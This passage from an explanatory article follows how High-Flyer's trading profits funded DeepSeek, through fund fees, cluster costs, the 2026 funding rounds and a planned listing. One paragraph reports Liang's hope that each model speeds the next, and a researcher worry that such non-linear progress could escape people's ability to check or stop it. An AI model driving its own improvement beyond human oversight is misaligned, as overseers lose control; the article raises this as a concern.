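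Liang gives a third version of his motives in the leaked investor transcript. He opens by saying that DeepSeek's founders never set out to make a certain amount of money or list on the stock market. He says the first few dozen employees would not have come if they had thought that way. By his account, they acted out of great goodwill towards the world and believed the work would be useful to humanity. He also says DeepSeek began with little money and few GPUs.

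The last claim makes a better founding story, but it is odd for a company that started with access to Fire-Flyer II. It makes sense if Liang was comparing DeepSeek with the leading American labs, or with what it wanted to buy in 2026.

The transcript's reliability is uncertain. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, as Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post when it began to spread. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, adds that speech recognition garbled some names from the recording, which is three hours and 44 minutes long. He finds the contents credible partly because Liang's pricing rule matches a 545% profit margin that DeepSeek published in 2025. This match is weak evidence because a forger could have looked up the figure.

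Accounts even differ on the audience. Fortune (2026) calls the meeting a discussion with staff, but in the transcript Liang opens by welcoming investors. His reaction to the leak may be the best sign that the transcript is real. ChinaTalk writes that he was reportedly so angry that he paused a new funding round, which would be a strange response to a fake.

If the words are his, they match the 2023 interview on one important point, since he said then that he probably could not find a commercial reason for the work. But his tone on business had changed. In the question session, translated by The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, he says that DeepSeek is a company, must earn enough to survive and needs to commercialise. Investors wanted to hear that, though the opening about goodwill also prepared them for a founder who would not put their profits first. Neither passage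 is good evidence about 2021, because Liang was describing how DeepSeek began, two years after High-Flyer bought the cluster.

### No mention of danger

Unlike the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, Liang has not given the dangers of advanced AI as one of his reasons for starting his company. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour meeting, and that he seems to find the pursuit of AGI worthwhile in itself. He does not raise them in the 2023 interview either. ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement describes unravelling the mystery of AGI "with curiosity" and does not mention safety.

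In 2026, Liang told the investors that each new model should help DeepSeek build the next one faster, and that progress could become non-linear as a result. Many AI researchers worry about this process because people might lose the ability to check or stop it. None of the 13 questions that The Low Down translated is about this risk.

Liang's silence is fair evidence that fear of AGI was not part of how he explained his work to journalists or investors. It can't show what he thinks in private or what precautions DeepSeek takes. A founder speaking to his investors has little reason to volunteer that the product might be dangerous, and Yu did not ask him about it in 2023.

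## How trading profits paid for AGI research

Liang could act on his curiosity because High-Flyer made a great deal of money. The fund paid for both clusters and then for DeepSeek, which took no outside investment until June 2026.

### How a hedge fund earns

Hedge fund managers usually charge two fees. The management fee is a fixed share of the money they look after, often 1% or 2% a year, and they collect it whether the fund gains or loses. The performance fee is a share of the gains, often 20%.

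Suppose clients put 1 billion yuan into a fund that charges a 1% management fee and 20% of profits, and its investments gain 30% in a year. The manager first takes 10 million yuan for the management fee. That leaves a gain of 290 million, of which the manager takes a fifth, or 58 million. The clients keep 232 million and the manager earns 68 million, most of it from the performance fee.

If the fund loses 20% the next year, the manager still collects about 12 million yuan but no performance fee. Many contracts also have a high-water mark, so the manager earns no more performance fees until the fund passes its previous peak. After a 20% loss, the fund has to gain 25% just to get back to that peak.

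A manager can also invest its own money in its funds and keep the whole gain. If 300 million of the 1 billion yuan belonged to the firm, a year with a 30% return would earn it 90 million on that money and just under 48 million in fees on the rest. This may matter a lot at High-Flyer, where outsiders have long believed that the firm's own money makes up a large share of what it manages, according to *从梁文锋到王琛* (徐, 2026).

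High-Flyer also sold its funds directly to clients. Liang told Yu that cutting out middlemen left the firm with more profit at the same size and performance.

### A fund that shrank on purpose

In the 2023 interview, 于 puts High-Flyer's assets in 2021 at 100 billion yuan. finews.asia's *China’s Biggest Quant Hedge Fund Apologizes* gives a slightly lower figure, about 90 billion around the end of that year, and Fortune gives $13.79 billion, or roughly 88 billion yuan. 徐 calls the 100 billion a rumour in one passage and treats it as fact in another. The figures would all fit a peak just above 100 billion followed by a decline, and finews.asia reports that assets had dropped notably.

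High-Flyer publicly apologized for its losses, saying it felt "deeply guilty." It said its AI had chosen reasonable stocks but timed the trades badly, and had taken more risk as the market grew more volatile. One of its funds fell 13% in three months, according to BloombergQuint. High-Flyer blamed the rapid growth of quantitative trading, which had left many firms making similar trades, and said it was controlling its own size.

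A fund manager can earn more by shrinking, because a large fund's orders move prices against it. A fund that tries to buy a tenth of a stock's daily trading volume will push up the price before it finishes buying. If a manager charges 1% of assets and 20% of the gains left after that fee, it earns 1.8 billion yuan on a 100 billion yuan fund that gains 5%, and about 2.3 billion on a 60 billion yuan fund that gains 15%. High-Flyer closed its funds to new money after 2021, 徐 writes, and its staff said in early 2025 that they had no plans to reopen them.

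High-Flyer lost money again in early 2024, when small-company shares fell sharply. In a letter that Reuters verified, it explained its poor results to investors and promised better risk management, according to New Straits Times' *Hedge Funds Struggle to Calm Investors* (2024). In January 2025, Fortune put High-Flyer's assets at $8 billion, or about 58 billion yuan.

High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, and the firm managed more than 70 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Part of the return came from a rising market. In 2024 High-Flyer had dropped its market-neutral strategies, which bet against the index to cancel out market movements, and switched to simply holding shares, according to the news site Aigazine.

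Aigazine estimates that a standard 1% management fee and 20% performance fee would have brought in over $700 million for 2025. Bloomberg's figures support an estimate of that size. If the funds ended the year with 70 billion yuan after a 56.6% gain, and nobody added or withdrew money, they started with about 45 billion and gained 25 billion. A 20% share of that gain is 5 billion yuan, or about $700 million, not counting the management fee. This assumes all the money was clients'. If much of it belonged to the firm or to Liang, fee income was lower, but the firm and Liang made much more in total.

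In the newest and highest estimate of High-Flyer's size, 徐 reports that it may have managed close to 140 billion yuan or more in July 2026. Analysts inferred this from the shareholdings behind its applications for newly listed shares, and the total may include the firm's own and related money. A fund closed to new clients could hardly have doubled from Bloomberg's 70 billion in seven months, so the two figures probably measure different things.

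High-Flyer's returns have been poor since the summer of 2026. 李 (2026), in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负*, lists nine of its products, all of which lost more than 20% in July. By the end of that month, eight were down for the year, by at most 3.84%, and the ninth was up 0.04%. All nine must therefore have gained at least 20% in the first half of the year. Chinese quantitative funds recovered somewhat in August, but products with a high-water mark would have had to make up the July loss before earning performance fees again.

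### The price of Fire-Flyer II and its upkeep

A 1% management fee on 100 billion yuan would bring in 1 billion yuan a year, about what High-Flyer spent on Fire-Flyer II. High-Flyer also had to pay salaries and other costs, and its actual fee rates may have differed, but at its 2021 size it could afford the cluster without borrowing or asking anyone's permission.

Running the cluster cost much less than buying it. Liang told 于 that electricity and maintenance came to only about 1% of the hardware cost per year, which would be 10 million yuan for Fire-Flyer II. The cluster draws about 3 megawatts, so in a year of continuous work it uses

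3,000 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 26.3 million kilowatt-hours

Ten million yuan would pay for that electricity only at 0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour or less, with nothing left for cooling or repairs. Industrial users in eastern China generally pay around 0.6 to 0.7 yuan. At 0.65 yuan, the bill would be about 17 million yuan, or 1.7% of the hardware cost. Cooling commonly adds between a fifth and a half to the bill, which would bring the total to between 2% and 2.6% of the hardware cost.

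Liang's figure could be right for electricity alone if the servers averaged 60% of that draw or less, but it was probably too low by about half. His broader point holds either way, because at the 20% annual loss of value that Yu suggested, the hardware would lose 200 million yuan in its first year, roughly ten times the likely power bill.

### DeepSeek on the fund's budget

High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023, named the new organisation DeepSeek in May and set up the company in July. Asked where the money would come from, Liang told Yu that High-Flyer was one of the funders and had an adequate research budget, but he gave no figure. He added that High-Flyer donated hundreds of millions of yuan to charity each year and could redirect some of that if necessary.

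High-Flyer also lent staff to the new lab while it was short of people. Its computers were a large contribution too. If renting equivalent cloud capacity for two years cost as much as a dedicated cluster, full use of Fire-Flyer II was worth about 500 million yuan a year.

Yu estimated that entering the field took 50 million yuan, plus about 10 million for each training run, but also gave Liang a figure of $300 million for the cost of competing. The figures differ partly because the cost depends on what a lab is trying to do. Liang said that copying existing models was cheap because a team could follow public papers and code and needed only a few attempts, while research was expensive because it required running and comparing many experiments.

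Liang expected little help from venture capital firms, which must eventually sell their stakes in young companies, usually within about ten years, to repay their own investors. He had spoken to several and found that many were wary of research and wanted products on sale as soon as possible. He said a lab that put research first would struggle to raise money from them, but DeepSeek already had computing power and engineers, which he counted as half of what it needed.

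Fortune gives a less idealistic reason for the new venture, writing that High-Flyer turned to advanced AI under regulatory pressure and in line with China's growing focus on the field. Quantitative funds were under pressure, and a politically favoured business would have been useful. But High-Flyer began work on the cluster in 2021, when it was growing fast, so regulation can explain the timing of DeepSeek better than the decision to buy the GPUs.

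Self-funding gave Liang unusual freedom. DeepSeek could release its models for anyone to download and put little effort into its consumer products, which it considered closing in 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Liang told investors that employees spent no more than half their time on assigned work and could use the rest for their own research if enough computing power was available. A venture investor hoping to sell its stake in a few years would probably have objected to at least some of this.

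### Why the fund was no longer enough

DeepSeek's costs rose much faster than High-Flyer's income. DeepSeek spent $168.5 million in all of 2025, then $1.54 billion on AI infrastructure alone in the first seven months of 2026. These figures come from the American outlet The Information, as cited in 송 (2026), *딥시크, 외부투자로 몸값 740억달러 껑충…2027년 상하이 IPO 정조준*.

The estimated $700 million in fees for 2025, an outstanding year for the fund, would have covered DeepSeek's spending that year about four times over, but less than half of the infrastructure bill for early 2026. DeepSeek's own sales brought in only $66.7 million over the same seven months. Its reported net loss of about $100 million was small relative to the infrastructure spending, probably because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years, but DeepSeek still needed the cash upfront.

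Ciel Qi, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, told reporters that High-Flyer's results had become unstable and that DeepSeek could no longer rely on it alone. The claim that DeepSeek needed more than High-Flyer's money is consistent with the figures. Unstable results are a weaker explanation for why it turned to outside investors, because it closed its first outside round in June, after a strong half-year for the fund and before the July losses.

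High-Flyer's cash also could not solve a problem with DeepSeek's employee share options, which nobody had priced because the company had no outside investors. Rivals could offer large salaries and, in some cases, shares that were rising quickly in value. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) names three important researchers who left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. An outside funding round sets a price for the options, and a stock market listing eventually lets employees sell their shares.

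Liang made a similar case to investors in May 2026. He warned that DeepSeek could lose momentum without money to keep its best people and expand its computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟明年第二季度在上海上市* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He was asking them for money, but the departures and the spending figures support his warning.

### The two rounds of 2026

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June and its second in the autumn. The amounts come from press reports, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the second-round amounts.

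| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Liang | about 20 billion | none reported |
| Tencent | about 10 billion | about 10 billion |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its funds | about 5 billion | about 10 billion |
| Value after the round | 330 to 400 billion | about 615.5 billion |

Liang was the largest investor in the first round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang invested 20 billion yuan of his own money. That is about four times the estimated fees for 2025, so he must have drawn on accumulated wealth. Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $16.7 billion before raising the figure to $36 billion in July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fortune rises to $36 billion* (2026). His contribution was worth about $3 billion,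 or 18% of the earlier estimate. Most of that money probably came from trading, so High-Flyer's profits were still funding much of DeepSeek in June, through Liang.

Reports differ on DeepSeek's valuation in its first funding round. Jiang puts the post-money valuation, which includes the cash raised, at about 400 billion yuan. 虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026) puts it at 338 to 350 billion, and DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) puts it at $52 billion, or about 350 billion yuan. Some outlets may have mistaken the pre-money valuation, which excludes the new cash, for the post-money one, since adding the 51 billion yuan raised to 350 billion gives 401 billion.

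News of a second round came in mid-July. ChinaTalk wrote in August that Liang had reportedly paused the round and postponed the listing after the transcript of the May meeting leaked. Any pause was short, since by 26 August the Wall Street Journal was reporting that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion. On 22 October the Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round, nearly twice the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

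Company records support part of this. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that 31 new partners appeared in November in a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. That is very close to the 17.1% that investors should own if they put in 105.5 billion yuan at a final value of 615.5 billion. But the records don't confirm the total. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (刘, 2026) reports that the partners' registered contributions come to only about 3.4 billion yuan.

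Liang took the investors' money without giving them much say. In the first round, every outside investor except a state AI fund paid into a partnership that he manages and received no votes in DeepSeek. 虎嗅网 adds that they agreed to hold their stakes for five years. 郑 writes that the second round also used this non-voting structure. In 2023 Liang had expected venture capital firms to reject a company that put research first. By 2026 several were willing to invest on these terms, but by then DeepSeek was famous and preparing to list, which gave them the prospect of selling their stakes.

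Even so, Liang has new obligations. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the second round, according to 刘, and they may have influence beyond their voting rights. Liang's own 20 billion yuan is about 13% of the money raised across both rounds.

### The plan to list

In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange issued guidance that lets developers of large AI models list on its STAR Market for technology companies before they make a profit. They must show strong technology and at least one widely used model, DoNews reports.

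In July, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected DeepSeek to file by the end of 2026 and list in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026) reported that by 9 September the broker CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's business and finances, but that the two had not signed an agreement to begin the formal preparation that precedes a Chinese listing. Later that month, DeepSeek hired the former venture investor Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer. In October, the Journal reported that DeepSeek might list early in 2027.

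As of the latest reports, from 19 November, DeepSeek plans to file by the end of 2026 and list during 2027. Regulators must still approve the listing, and Liang has reportedly postponed it once. A public company would have to publish accounts and answer to shareholders who can sell at any time, which is very different from the arrangement he described in 2023.

### Whose money it was

Some of the money that built DeepSeek came from other investors in China's stock market. Investors as a group earn the market's average return, before costs, so anyone who beats it does so at the expense of others who fall short. Fortune reports that at least five High-Flyer funds beat their benchmarks by more than 20% on average over five years. It also cites the New York Times, which noted that High-Flyer had profited from the impulsive trading of the small investors who dominate the Chinese market.

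On this view, many small investors unknowingly helped pay for AGI research. This fits poorly with the restraint Liang presents as part of DeepSeek's character. He told investors that the lab turns down projects outside its main mission, even when they could improve its products, but High-Flyer showed no similar reluctance to take profitable trades.

Many investors also blamed quantitative funds for the July 2026 crash. 虎嗅网 argues that outside shocks and profit-taking, not the funds, started the fall, but that the funds made it worse because many used similar strategies and sold at the same time.

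Liang's defenders can reply that running a fund is a separate job with its own duties. Clients pay High-Flyer to earn the best return it can within the rules, and a manager who passed up good trades out of sympathy for the other side would be failing them. Holding back would not have protected small investors much either, since rival funds would have taken most of the same trades. Not all of High-Flyer's profit came at others' expense, particularly in 2025, when the whole market rose.

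This reply works well for clients' money but less well for money that belonged to High-Flyer or Liang, because no client was owed those gains and Liang was free to forgo them. That part of the money may have been large, and it probably supplied much of the 20 billion yuan he put into DeepSeek.
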